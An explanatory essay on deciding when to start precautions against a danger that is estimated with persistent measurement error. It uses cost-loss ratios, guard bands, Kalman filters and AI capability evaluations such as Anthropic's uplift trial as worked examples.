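# When to start precautions against a danger that can only be estimated with persistent error

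## The decision problem and its terms

Deciding when to start a precaution is a problem in decision theory and economics. It arises when a danger may grow over time, the precaution is expensive or hard to undo, and nobody can observe the danger directly. For example, a fisheries agency restricts catches based on surveys that sample only part of the stock, and a central bank raises interest rates because it estimates that the economy is running above capacity. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) face the same problem when they test whether a new model could help someone do serious harm.

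One such company, Anthropic, faced this problem in May 2025 with a model named Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stricter safeguards, the "ASL-3" standard, for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. To test this, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while another group also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the control group an average of 25% (± 13 points) and the group with the model 63% (± 13 points), which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53 times. In its threat analysis, Anthropic had set the acceptable range at 2.8 times or less and significant added risk at 5 times or more. Opus 4 was slightly below the lower figure, but Anthropic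 applied the stricter safeguards anyway because it could not rule out that they were needed. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 1.70 times and was released without them.

The numbers give some reason for that caution. Had the control group averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have meant an uplift of 2.86 times, just outside the acceptable range. Anthropic's other tests of Opus 4 gave mixed results. The model scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the 0.80 that Anthropic took as a sign of dangerous skill. On a second it scored 0.72, in a middle range that required more evaluation. On a set of 33 knowledge questions, it beat experts on 17, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Every participant in the planning trial also made critical errors, which suggests less danger than the averages do.

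### The terms

The *hidden state*, x, is the true level of what matters, which nobody observes directly. In Anthropic's case, it is how much the model would really help a would-be attacker. A *reading*, y, is one measurement of x, including its error, such as the figure of 2.53. After all the readings so far, the decision-maker's belief about x has a mean m, called the *estimate*, and a standard deviation s, called the *estimation uncertainty*. The variance, s squared, is also written P.

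Two further quantities are easy to confuse. The *critical level* is the value of the hidden state above which serious harm becomes possible without precautions. The *action threshold* is the value of the estimate at which precautions start. The critical level is a fact about the world, whether or not anyone knows it, while the action threshold is a choice, and the distance between them is the *safety margin*. If the uplift trial alone had decided the matter, Anthropic's action threshold must have lain somewhere above 1.70 and no higher than 2.53, since it acted on the one result and not on the other. In fact it weighed several tests together. (Where the danger lies in a quantity that falls, such as a fish stock, "above" becomes "below" and the rest carries over.)

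The errors in the readings come in kinds that call for different treatment, and a bathroom scale is enough to show why. Suppose that a scale always reads two kilos light and that its needle also jitters by about half a kilo from one weighing to the next. Someone who weighs 80 kilos steps on it a hundred times. Each reading is then

y = x − 2 + e,

where e is the jitter. The jitter is *random error*: it comes afresh at each reading, and averaging removes it. Over a hundred weighings its standard deviation shrinks by a factor of ten, from 0.5 to 0.05 kilos. The average settles very precisely at 78 kilos, which is wrong, and another hundred weighings would leave it there.

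The missing two kilos are a *persistent error*, one that carries over from one reading to the next, so that averaging removes it slowly or not at all. A persistent error that stays constant over time is an *offset*. A persistent error can also change slowly. For example, when a spring softens with age, the error barely changes from day to day but differs noticeably after a year.

An offset of known size does no harm, because the owner of the scale can correct for it by adding two kilos. But suppose the size is unknown, and the owner knows only that cheap scales tend to be wrong by about two kilos in either direction, with no other information about the weight. If the random error of a single weighing is 0.5 kilos, the estimation uncertainty after one weighing is the square root of 0.5² + 2², or 2.06 kilos. After a hundred weighings it is still 2.00 kilos. Weighing a bag of flour of known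 weight would reduce the uncertainty far more, and so would using a second scale, provided that it does not share the first one's fault.

Anthropic's trial contained both kinds of error. Chance decided which 8 or 10 people were in each group, and repeating the trial with new participants would average that error out. The other error came from using written plans to stand in for real attempts to make a weapon. Anthropic described text-based trials as much weaker proxies for real attempts, which also depend on hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence, and it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world. Repeating the same design would not remove this error. Anthropic considered it conservative to apply a similar uplift threshold to a written trial, which implies that it expected such trials to overstate the real help.

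### Three kinds of uncertainty

People who call a danger "uncertain" may mean that they do not know where the state is now, where the critical level lies, or how the state will move. These kinds of uncertainty call for different remedies.

Garcia (2024), in *Optimal Timing of Environmental Policy Under Partial Information*, uses Tsur and Zemel's term "ignorance uncertainty" for uncertainty about the present state. His example is the Living Planet Index, which tracks the state of the world's biodiversity by following thousands of vertebrate populations. Governments use the index to measure progress, yet its confidence bands are wide. The policymaker in Garcia's model never sees the stock of natural capital and has to infer it by combining a noisy signal with her earlier beliefs.

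Even a perfect measurement of the state would not show where harm begins. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to derive common danger thresholds for AI models, and bases those for misuse risks on expected harm. It arrives at a minimum threshold for cyberattacks, but with important quantitative uncertainties. For biological risks, it lacks a key input, experts' estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of an attack. Anthropic's own figures left a similar gap between the 2.8 times it considered acceptable and the 5 times it considered a significant added risk.

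A planner may know the current state and still be uncertain how it will change. Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous (2023), in *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*, model a planner who sees today's cost of pollution exactly but does not know whether the trend is up or down. The planner learns the trend by watching costs over time, and cuts emissions once the probability of a rising trend is high enough. The required probability increases as time passes and evidence accumulates.

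For the first two kinds of uncertainty, only the distance between the state and the critical level matters. Suppose the owner of the bathroom scale wants to climb an old ladder. Whether it holds depends on how far the breaking load exceeds the climber's weight. If the weight is uncertain by 3 kilos (one standard deviation) and the breaking load by 4, and the two errors are independent, the gap is uncertain by the square root of 3² + 4², which is 5 kilos. Another climber who knows his weight exactly, but whose estimate of the breaking load is uncertain by 5 kilos, runs the same risk at the same expected gap. If that gap is 10 kilos and the errors are normally distributed, the ladder breaks in about 2% of cases.

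So a decision-maker can combine doubt about the critical level with doubt about the state and work with a single number, the gap between them. Error in the critical level then acts as an unknown offset, because weighing the climber repeatedly does not reveal the strength of the ladder. Errors common to both sides cancel. If the manufacturer measured the breaking load with the same scale, which reads two kilos too low, the gap between the two figures is still right. Errors in Anthropic's knowledge questions partly cancel in this way, because human experts answered the same 33 questions and a question that is too easy raises both scores. But they cancel only in the comparison with experts, which does not show how much harm expert-level answers would make possible. The single number is also enough only if the harm depends on the gap alone.

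Uncertainty about future movement, which does not fold in this way, determines how quickly today's reading becomes outdated and how long a decision-maker can safely leave the precautions off. It does not affect whether the ladder holds today.

### Two mistakes and what they cost

A decision-maker acts too early if the precautions start while the state is below the critical level, and too late if they are not yet running when the state passes it.

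Acting too early imposes the burdens of the precautions, with little benefit until the danger arrives. Garcia lists lost jobs and stranded assets among the costs of environmental policy. For AI, precautions often make the product less useful. OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models in November 2026 with tighter default limits on help with cybersecurity. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), it acknowledged that the limits block some legitimate research into software flaws and that the models are less useful than their predecessor for permitted security work. OpenAI had judged the danger real, so this example illustrates the burden of precautions rather than a case of acting too early. Acting too late allows harm in the meantime, some of which may be permanent.

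Lowering the action threshold makes starting precautions too late less likely and starting them too early more likely. While estimates remain uncertain, no threshold can eliminate both mistakes, and only better estimates can reduce both at once. Anthropic's tests involve the same tradeoff. It designs "rule-out" tests to show that a model is safely below a capability threshold, and "rule-in" tests, with higher bars, to show that a model has crossed one. A result between the two bars shows neither, so the developer must decide which mistake it would rather risk.

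How much harm each mistake does depends heavily on what can be undone. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) describes two kinds of irreversibility. Money spent on a policy is sunk, which favours waiting. A power station, for example, cannot return its scrubbers if the pollution turns out to be mild. Damage to an ecosystem can be equally permanent, which favours acting now.

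He illustrates the balance with a policy that has a sunk cost of $2 billion and ends the emission of a pollutant that does $20 of damage per ton each year. In ten years, the damage will turn out to be either $10 or $30 per ton, with equal probability. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation favours adopting the policy at once, with a net gain of $0.5 billion. But a government that waits ten years, and then adopts the policy only if the damage is high, does better by $87 million. If the pollutant breaks down at 1% a year instead of 2%, with the policy's cost and the uncertainty about damage per ton unchanged, the damage lasts longer and immediate action is better by $162 million.

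### Where the problem comes from

The problem comes from the economics of irreversible decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, objected that studies of pollution damage had treated probabilities as certainties. They considered wild land that could never be restored after development, and found that preserving it has an extra value when people may later learn what it is worth. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. For a pollutant that never disperses, their reasoning favours polluting less now. Pindyck (1998, published in 2000), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, notes that the effect becomes ambiguous when the policy also has sunk costs. In that paper and its 2002 successor, he treated the question as one of timing, asking at what level of a randomly moving quantity society should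 adopt the policy. He found that more volatility generally means waiting for a higher level. Balikcioglu, Fackler and Pindyck (2011), in *Solving optimal timing problems in environmental economics*, reported that the closed-form solutions in both papers were wrong and computed numerical ones instead. The ten-year example above does not depend on the closed-form solutions. The more important limitation here is that Pindyck's decision-maker sees the present state perfectly, though not the future, and Garcia singles out this assumption as the one to drop.

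The decision-maker must first compare the harm of taking precautions needlessly with the harm of taking them too late. This comparison determines how probable the danger must be to justify precautions, and hence where the action threshold lies for a given estimation uncertainty. Getting that uncertainty right requires a model of the error that separates the part averaging removes from the part that remains. Only then can the decision-maker judge whether another round of measurement would teach enough to justify the harm risked in the meantime. Because the assumptions about harms and errors may be badly wrong, the last step is to check them against experience in fields such as fisheries and central banking, where people have acted on poor estimates for decades and have had time to find out how wrong they were.

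## Setting the threshold for a single decision

Highway authorities face a small version of this problem on winter evenings. Suppose that gritting a road costs $1,000, and that ice on an ungritted road causes $8,000 of accidents and delays. If the chance of ice is 20%, not gritting costs $1,600 on average, so gritting is cheaper. If the chance is 5%, not gritting costs $400 on average, so it is the cheaper option. The two options cost the same at 12.5%, which is the cost of gritting divided by the loss it prevents.

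More generally, suppose that precautions cost C and prevent a loss L, which occurs if the hidden state is above the critical level and the precautions are off. If the state has a probability p of being above the critical level, leaving the precautions off costs pL on average, while starting them costs C. Precautions are therefore worthwhile when

p > p* = C/L.

This is the cost-loss rule, which meteorologists have used in some form since the 1920s. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, lists cost-loss ratios that researchers have estimated for real decisions: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads. He adds that low ratios are probably more common than high ones.

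The threshold depends only on the ratio of the precaution's cost to the loss it would prevent, so two people can agree on the danger and still act differently. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) considers whether to send an answer for review before releasing it. If the probability of a fault is 0.30, review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not when it costs 40%. *GenCast* (2023) tests a machine-learning weather model's forecasts at many different ratios because preparing for extreme weather is often worthwhile even when its probability is small.

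L has to be the loss that the precautions prevent, which may be less than the whole harm. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) handles this case by adding a third quantity, M, the total cost if the harm occurs despite the precautions, including the cost of the precautions themselves. The required probability becomes C/(L + C − M), where L is now the whole harm, and it rises as the precautions prevent less. Suppose that precautions cost 5 (C) and the whole harm is 100 (L). If the precautions prevent all of the harm, M is 5 and the required probability is 0.05. If they prevent only half, M is 55 and the required probability doubles to 0.10.

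### From a probability to a threshold

Decision-makers often have an estimate rather than a probability. Suppose that their belief about the hidden state follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The probability that the state is above the critical level is then

p = Φ((m − critical level) / s),

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. Setting p equal to p* and solving for m gives

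action threshold = critical level − z × s.

Here z is the 1 − p* quantile of the standard normal distribution, the point with a share p* of the distribution above it. The safety margin is z times s.

For example, let s be 0.5. If precautions cost 5% of the loss, p* is 0.05 and z is 1.64, so the action threshold is 0.82 below the critical level. If they cost 60% of the loss, z is −0.25 and the threshold is 0.13 above the critical level.

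| p* = C/L | z | Action threshold relative to the critical level, s = 0.5 | Same, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.09 | 1.55 below | 3.09 below |
| 0.05 | 1.64 | 0.82 below | 1.64 below |
| 0.125 | 1.15 | 0.58 below | 1.15 below |
| 0.5 | 0 | equal | equal |
| 0.6 | −0.25 | 0.13 above | 0.25 above |
| 0.9 | −1.28 | 0.64 above | 1.28 above |

Uncertainty therefore brings action forward only when p* is below one half. If precautions impose little burden, p* is low and the close decisions arise while the estimate is still below the critical level, so more uncertainty makes it more likely that the state is above it. If precautions are burdensome, the close decisions arise when the estimate is already above the critical level, and more uncertainty makes it more likely that the state is below it. So when one person cites uncertainty as a reason for caution and another cites it as a reason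 for delay, they may disagree only about how burdensome the precautions are. Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 is consistent with a low p*, since the company acted on an uplift that was still within its acceptable range.

The rule does not require a normal distribution. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) gives an equivalent rule, which is to act if the 1 − C/L quantile of the forecast is above the critical level. For a C/L of 0.1, this is the 90% quantile, which the state has a 10% chance of exceeding. Someone whose belief follows a skewed distribution can use this quantile directly.

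The rule requires the probabilities to be right. In *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026), it holds for perfectly calibrated forecasts, where events given a 10% probability happen 10% of the time. Suppose a decision-maker with a p* of 0.05 takes s to be 0.5 when it should be 1. She sets her threshold 0.82 below the critical level, expecting a 5% chance of danger there, but the actual chance is 21%. This mistake is easy to make because a persistent error can keep s large even when many readings agree closely.

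### Losses that grow with the danger

So far the harm has been all or nothing, but many harms grow gradually. For these, the *break-even level* is the state at which the harm equals C. Someone who could observe the state would start precautions at that level, but someone who cannot has to compare C with the average harm over all possible states.

If harm rises in a straight line, a state one unit above the estimate m adds as much harm as a state one unit below removes, so the average harm equals the harm at m. The action threshold then equals the break-even level, however large s is. This holds only if the line continues in both directions. Suppose harm is zero up to the critical level and then rises by 1 per unit, and precautions cost 0.5. The break-even level is 0.50 above the critical level, but at s = 0.5 the action threshold is only 0.45 above it, because harm cannot fall below zero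 to offset the greater harm in states above the estimate.

A larger shift occurs if harm grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(kx). The average harm is then larger than the harm at m by a factor of e^(k²s²/2), and

action threshold = break-even level − k × s²/2.

If harm rises tenfold with each unit, k is 2.30, and the threshold lies 0.29 below the break-even level at s = 0.5 and 1.15 below it at s = 1. Doubling the uncertainty quadruples this shift, whereas with all-or-nothing harm it only doubles the margin. The cost of precautions determines the break-even level but does not affect the shift, so under exponential harm, uncertainty brings action forward even when precautions are expensive.

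Harm that levels off has the opposite effect. For example, once pollution has killed most of the fish in a lake, more pollution does little further damage. If the state is higher than expected, harm is only slightly greater, but if it is lower, harm is much less. The average harm is therefore less than the harm at m, and the action threshold rises. If harm approaches its ceiling in proportion to 1 − e^(−kx), the threshold is k × s²/2 above the break-even level, the same distance that exponential growth would put it below.

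This also explains why the margin changes sign when harm is all or nothing. If the jump in harm is smoothed slightly, it becomes an S-shaped curve that bends upwards below the critical level and flattens out above it. The decision falls on the lower part of the curve when precautions are cheap and on the upper part when they are expensive.

### Offsets and guard bands

A decision-maker who knows the size of an offset can either correct the readings for it or move the threshold by the same amount, but not both.

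The bathroom scale reads two kilos light and has a random error of 0.5 kilos. Suppose a climber weighs himself on it once before using a ladder that breaks under anyone heavier than 100 kilos. With a p* of 0.05, he should stay off the ladder if his estimated weight is above 99.2 kilos, which corresponds to a reading above 97.2. If he does not know the size of the offset, s rises from 0.5 to 2.06 kilos and the safety margin rises from 0.8 to 3.4, so he should stay off if the reading is above 96.6.

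Metrology, the science of measurement, has a standard version of this procedure. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) is the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) edition of a joint guide, JCGM 106. It covers cases where inspectors must accept or reject an item from an imperfect measurement, after correcting for any significant offset they know of. The critical level is a *tolerance limit*, such as 10 nanograms of mercury per litre of waste water. Inspectors compare the measured value with an *acceptance limit*, and the gap between the two limits is a *guard band*.

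An inspector who wants to avoid accepting bad items puts the acceptance limit inside the tolerance limit. The standard ISO 14253-1 puts it two standard deviations inside by default, so an accepted item has at most a 2.3% chance of breaching the tolerance limit. Under the cost-loss rule, this treats accepting a bad item as about 44 times as costly as rejecting an item.

Police enforcing a speed limit put the guard band on the other side, because they want to be sure before they issue a ticket. In OIML's example, the limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% of the measured speed. The police need a reading of about 107 km/h to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding. A p* of 0.999 makes sense only if a wrongful ticket is about a thousand times as bad as a missed offence. When buyer and seller agree to share the risk, they may use no guard band, which corresponds to a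 p* of one half.

Uncertainty about s also widens the band. Another of the guide's examples is a screening test for nandrolone, a banned growth promoter that occurs naturally in some animals up to a limit of 2.00 micrograms per litre. The laboratory has estimated its measurement error from only ten samples, so for 95% confidence that a sample is over the limit, it multiplies that error by 1.83 instead of 1.64 and treats a sample as suspect from 2.37 micrograms per litre.

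Metrologists usually set the acceptable probability of error by convention instead of deriving it from C and L. *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from Britain's accreditation service, UKAS, includes worked examples of rules that accept an item when the probability of false acceptance is no higher than a chosen maximum. OIML treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision because it depends on the consequences. Its guide also treats the tolerance limit as fixed, but the critical level for an ecosystem or an AI model is uncertain, and s has to include that uncertainty.

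### Kaivanto's model of AI regulation

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, derives a threshold of this kind for AI regulators. Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under the innovation principle, regulators must take full account of how their rules affect innovation. Lobbyists often set the two principles against each other, but Kaivanto argues that their weak forms are compatible because both require the regulator to weigh the losses from mistaken bans against the losses from mistaken approvals.

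He uses signal detection theory, a method for separating two groups with an imperfect test. An innovation is either harmless or harmful, and a scientific study gives it a score that tends to be higher if it is harmful. The regulator intervenes when the score is above a cutoff. At the best cutoff, the score is more likely to come from a harmful innovation than from a harmless one by a factor of

[P(harmless) / P(harmful)] × [extra cost of a mistaken ban / extra cost of a mistaken approval].

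If a ban costs C whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a loss of L when it is, then an unnecessary ban has an extra cost of C and a failure to ban has an extra cost of L − C. The condition then reduces to the cost-loss rule, which favors a ban when the probability of harm, given the score, exceeds C/L.

Kaivanto adds a measure of how well science can tell harmful innovations from harmless ones. This *discriminability* is the gap between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose that half of all innovations are harmful and that C/L is 0.05. If discriminability is 1, his formula sets the cutoff so low that the regulator stops 99.3% of the harmless innovations as well as nearly all the harmful ones. If discriminability is 3, the regulator stops only 30% of the harmless ones and still catches more than 99% of the harmful ones. The best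 cutoff also depends on the proportion of innovations that are harmful. If that proportion falls to one in a hundred and discriminability is 1, the best cutoff stops 1.6% of the harmless innovations but only 12.5% of the harmful ones.

Kaivanto divides the results into three zones. In the red zone, mistaken approvals are so much worse than mistaken bans that practically any score justifies intervention. In the green zone, mistaken bans are so much worse that practically no score does. In the amber zone between them, he recommends waiting and monitoring. In the example with equal numbers of harmful and harmless innovations and a discriminability of 1, cutting C/L from 0.05 to 0.02 raises the share of harmless innovations stopped to 99.97%, which is within the red zone at the tolerance Kaivanto uses for illustration.

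If scientists cannot tell harmful innovations from harmless ones at all, the amber zone disappears and only the expected costs of the two mistakes matter. Similarly, as s grows, the cost-loss rule moves the action threshold further below the critical level if p* is under one half, and further above it if p* is over one half. Kaivanto sees this as a source of polarisation, because people who distrust the science of AI risk have only their own view of the costs to go on, so some call for a ban and others for no restrictions.

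The advice to wait in the amber zone has weaker support than the advice in the other two zones, because the basic model covers only a single date. An intermediate cutoff means that today's study should influence the decision, but not that a later study would be worth waiting for. Kaivanto allows for this by adding the value of future information to the loss from a mistaken approval, but someone has to calculate that value separately. He also points to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of limited size and duration. A sandbox caps the possible harm, so it can keep an innovation in the amber zone while the regulator learns more.

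### When the loss is a catastrophe

One objection to all these rules is that nobody can put a price on a catastrophe. Kaivanto concedes that interest groups dispute the costs of error. He also thinks that general-purpose AI models have too many possible uses for anyone to identify all those costs, and concludes that his model cannot justify sandboxing them.

A rough ratio of loss to cost is often enough. At s = 0.5, raising the loss from 20 times the cost of precautions to 1,000 times moves the action threshold from 0.82 to 1.55 below the critical level. If belief is roughly normal, a fifty-fold disagreement about the loss therefore matters slightly less than a twofold disagreement about s. People who choose a threshold without stating a ratio still imply one. Someone who starts precautions 0.25 below the critical level, at the same s, acts when the probability of danger is 31%, which implies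 a loss of about three times the cost. A rough ratio is not enough when people disagree about whether C/L is above or below one half, because they will disagree about which way uncertainty should move the threshold.

Another objection is that a very large L makes the rule require action at almost any estimate. The objection has force when p* is very small, because the threshold then depends on the far tail of the belief, about which ordinary readings provide very little information. Suppose that the loss is a million times the cost of precautions. With a normal belief, z is 4.75, so at s = 0.5 the threshold lies 2.4 below the critical level, which is early but not absurd. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which makes extreme surprises more likely than the normal does, puts the threshold about 30 below the critical level with the same standard deviation. At a p* of 0.05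 the choice of distribution hardly matters, since the margin is 0.82 with the normal distribution and 0.68 with the t distribution.

Aversion to extreme losses strengthens the case for action further. Richardson's derivation minimises average expense over many occasions, but people facing a catastrophe may care more about avoiding the worst outcomes. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, simulated a month of daily warnings about a hazard that occurs on one day in 30, with a C/L of 0.1. Average losses were lowest when the forecaster issued false alarms on 8% of the safe days, but minimising extreme losses required false alarms on 23% of them.

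Part of the reply is that such calculations often overstate L or understate C. If precautions prevent only a thousandth of a loss that is a million times their cost, p* is one in a thousand, not one in a million. Precautions can also do harm, and counting that harm raises p*. Kaivanto's example is the international phase-out of CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. Some of the substitutes proved toxic in animal tests, and some cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries.

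An infinite L would make the rule useless, because any probability above zero would then justify any precaution. Someone who claimed that delaying innovation has an infinite cost could use the same logic to reject every precaution. Kaivanto therefore requires all costs to be finite. He also rejects the common remedy of ignoring every risk below some fixed probability, since a probability alone does not show how much is at stake.

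He also insists that regulators assess each possible intervention with its own costs, which removes much of the remaining objection. A large loss may justify cheap precautions at a low estimate without justifying expensive ones. Suppose that monitoring costs 0.1% of the loss it prevents, stricter safeguards 5% and a complete halt 60%, counting for each only the loss that milder measures would not have prevented. At s = 0.5, with a normal belief, monitoring should start when the estimate is 1.55 below the critical level and the safeguards when it is 0.82 below, while the halt should wait until it is 0.13 above.

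## Modelling an error that more measurement does not remove

The safety margin in each of these examples is z times s, so underestimating s makes the margin too small. It is easy to underestimate s when readings share an error.

To see how much this matters, write each reading as

y = x + b + e,

where x is the hidden state, b is the persistent error and e is the random error. Suppose for now that neither x nor b changes, that b is as likely to be positive as negative, and that the decision-maker knows nothing about x except what the readings show. She takes n readings and uses their average as her estimate. Averaging divides the variance of the random error by n but leaves the offset at full size, so the variance of the estimate is

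P = variance of b + (variance of e) / n.

However many readings she takes, P never falls below the variance of b.

Suppose the offset has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the random error in each reading has a standard deviation of 0.6. After one reading, the variance P is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, and its square root s is 0.72. After nine readings, P is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 and s is 0.45. After 100 readings, s is 0.40, and further readings barely reduce it.

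Suppose an analyst knows that a single reading is typically wrong by 0.72 but treats all of that error as random. After 100 readings, he divides 0.72 by ten and believes that s is 0.07. If he wants to start precautions when the risk reaches 5%, he sets his action threshold 0.12 below the critical level, when it should be 0.67 below. By the time his estimate reaches that threshold, the probability of danger is already 38%.

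| Readings | Actual s | s if all the error were random | Actual risk at a threshold meant for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 5% |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 19% |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 46% |

His mistake gets worse as he collects more data, because his margin shrinks towards zero while the real uncertainty does not. He could not detect the mistake from the readings, because the offset moves all of them together and they scatter around their average by only 0.6. If he estimated the error from that scatter, as people often do, he would put s at 0.06 and act at a risk of 40%.

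The formula also shows where to spend money on measurement. Going from nine readings to 100 lowers s from 0.45 to 0.40. Taking only nine readings but halving the standard deviation of the offset, for example by calibrating the instrument, lowers s to 0.28.

### Errors that change slowly

Many persistent errors last for a while and then fade. A simple model makes each error equal to φ times the previous one plus a fresh random shock. The *autocorrelation* φ is 0 for purely random error and approaches 1 for an error that hardly changes. Over a long series, n readings with such errors reduce the uncertainty about a fixed state only as much as

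n(1 − φ) / (1 + φ)

independent readings would. Statisticians call this the *effective sample size*. At φ = 0.5, three readings count as one. At φ = 0.9, 19 readings count as one, and at φ = 0.99 it takes 199.

The formula is an approximation that works best for long series. At φ = 0.9, it gives 190 readings as equivalent to 10 independent ones, and the exact figure for their average is 10.5. For 19 readings, the formula gives 1, but the exact figure is 1.8.

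Measuring more often does not solve the problem. Suppose φ is 0.9 from one day to the next. If an analyst takes two readings a day instead of one, the autocorrelation between neighbouring readings rises to 0.95, and each reading provides about half as much information. Only measuring over a longer period helps, because it gives the error time to change.

The post *statistics and climate* (2011), on the climate blog Science of Doom, makes the same correction by multiplying the standard error of the average by the square root of (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). At φ = 0.9 this factor is 4.4. Someone who leaves it out and aims to act at a 5% risk will act at about 35%, however long the series. The same mistake affects tests for trends. According to the teaching note *serial correlation*, when autocorrelation is 0.9, more than half of such tests can find a trend that does not exist, and more data does not help.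 For this reason, Santer, Wigley and colleagues used an effective sample size to test trends in atmospheric temperature in *Statistical significance of trends and trend differences* (2000).

A small effective sample also makes the size of the error harder to estimate. In the worked example in *Accounting for Autocorrelation*, the correction raises the standard error and also raises the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval from 1.98 to 2.51.

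An analyst who makes these corrections can still reach any precision by waiting long enough, unless the error is an offset. But the analyst cannot tell an autocorrelated error from an offset using a short series. At φ = 0.99, 82% of an error remains after 20 readings, apart from new shocks, so it looks much like an offset.

### Tracking a moving state

If the state changes, old readings become outdated and a plain average gives them too much weight. The *Kalman filter*, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960, replaces the average with a running estimate. In *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter*, Welch and Bishop (2004) distinguish the *a priori* estimate, made just before a reading, from the *a posteriori* estimate, made just after it.

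Suppose that the state changes each month by a random amount with a mean of zero and a variance of Q. The analyst takes one reading a month, with a random error of variance R and, for now, no persistent error. Each month she takes four steps:

1. She predicts the state. Her best guess is last month's estimate, m, but the state may have moved, so the variance rises from P to P + Q.
2. She calculates how much weight to give the new reading. This weight is the *gain*, K = (P + Q) / (P + Q + R). It is near 1 if the prediction is much less certain than the reading and near 0 if the reading is much less certain.
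3. She moves the estimate towards the reading by the gain times the difference between them, so the new estimate is m + K(y − m).
4. She reduces the variance to (1 − K)(P + Q).

For example, if m = 1, P = 0.32, Q = 0.04 and R = 0.36, the variance of the prediction is 0.36, so the gain is 0.5. A reading of 2 then gives a new estimate of 1.5, with variance 0.18. The next month's gain is 0.38. After many months the gain settles at 0.28 and s at 0.32, because each month's movement then adds as much uncertainty as each reading removes.

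If the state does not change, s keeps falling towards zero, as it does for an average of purely random errors. *A Kalman Filter in Action* uses the filter to estimate a constant voltage from readings with a random error of 0.1 volts. Starting with no other information, the filter would give an s of 0.01 volts after 100 readings. It would give the same s if the voltmeter always read 0.3 volts too high, because it calculates s from the assumed variances without using the readings.

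This weakness remains in larger filters. Weather forecasters combine a model with new observations in much the same way, and their models also have persistent errors. Bach (2026), in *Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction*, analyses a Kalman filter whose model is wrong by a constant amount at each step. The constant does not appear in the equation for the filter's uncertainty, so the filter gives the same s whether or not its model is biased.

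### Adding the offset as a second hidden variable

The standard remedy, which goes back to Friedland in 1969, is to estimate the persistent error along with the state. The analyst keeps an estimate and a variance for each, and the covariance between them. When a reading differs from her prediction, she attributes part of the difference to the state and part to the persistent error, in proportions that depend on how uncertain she is about each. If the persistent error fades, she predicts its value next month by multiplying her current estimate by φ, and she includes the variance of the new shock in the variance of that prediction.

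A case with a constant offset and no random error shows what this method can and cannot do. Suppose that before any readings, the state has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, while the offset has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.25. The reading is their sum, so its variance is 1.25, of which the state contributes 80%. If the first reading is 2, the analyst attributes 1.6 to the state and 0.4 to the offset. The variance of the state falls to

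1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.2.

The variance of the offset is now also 0.2. The state and the offset must add up to 2, so if the state is 0.3 higher than she thinks, the offset is 0.3 lower.

Let the second reading be 2.3. Subtracting the first reading from it gives

(x₂ + b) − (x₁ + b) = x₂ − x₁ = 0.3.

The subtraction cancels the offset, so the analyst knows exactly how far the state has moved. She raises her estimate from 1.6 to 1.9, but she has learned nothing about whether 1.6 was right. The new estimate has the same error as the old one, and its variance is still 0.2. The same subtraction works for every later reading. After a thousand readings, she knows the whole path of the state relative to its starting point, but s is still 0.45.

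Random error makes the problem worse. With the same starting variances and the monthly figures from the previous example (Q = 0.04 and R = 0.36), s settles at 0.55. An analyst who uses the simple filter, without an offset, believes s is 0.32. If she plans to act when the risk reaches 5%, the actual risk when she acts is 17%.

Childs, Ott and Riddiough (1999), in *Valuation and Information Acquisition Policy for Claims Written on Noisy Real Assets*, obtain a similar result for assets such as buildings, which owners value from appraisals and infrequent sales. In their basic model, the error variance of the first valuation stays in the owner's uncertainty until she pays for better information. If new errors also accumulate and never fade, the uncertainty grows. For example, if s starts at 0.40, the true value moves with a variance of 0.01 a year and new errors accumulate with a variance of 0.03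 a year, their formula gives an s of 0.48 after ten years. In another version, errors fade, and the uncertainty settles at the same level wherever it began. With the same movement in the true value, and errors that have a long-run standard deviation of 0.4 and lose about 40% of their size each year, s settles at 0.25.

Bach proves that for linear models, no statistical method that uses only the observations can detect an error equivalent to a constant shift that the observations do not show. In the proof, shifting the system's entire true path by that amount leaves the observations the same. A longer record does not help, because only the analyst's prior belief distinguishes the shifted path from the true one.

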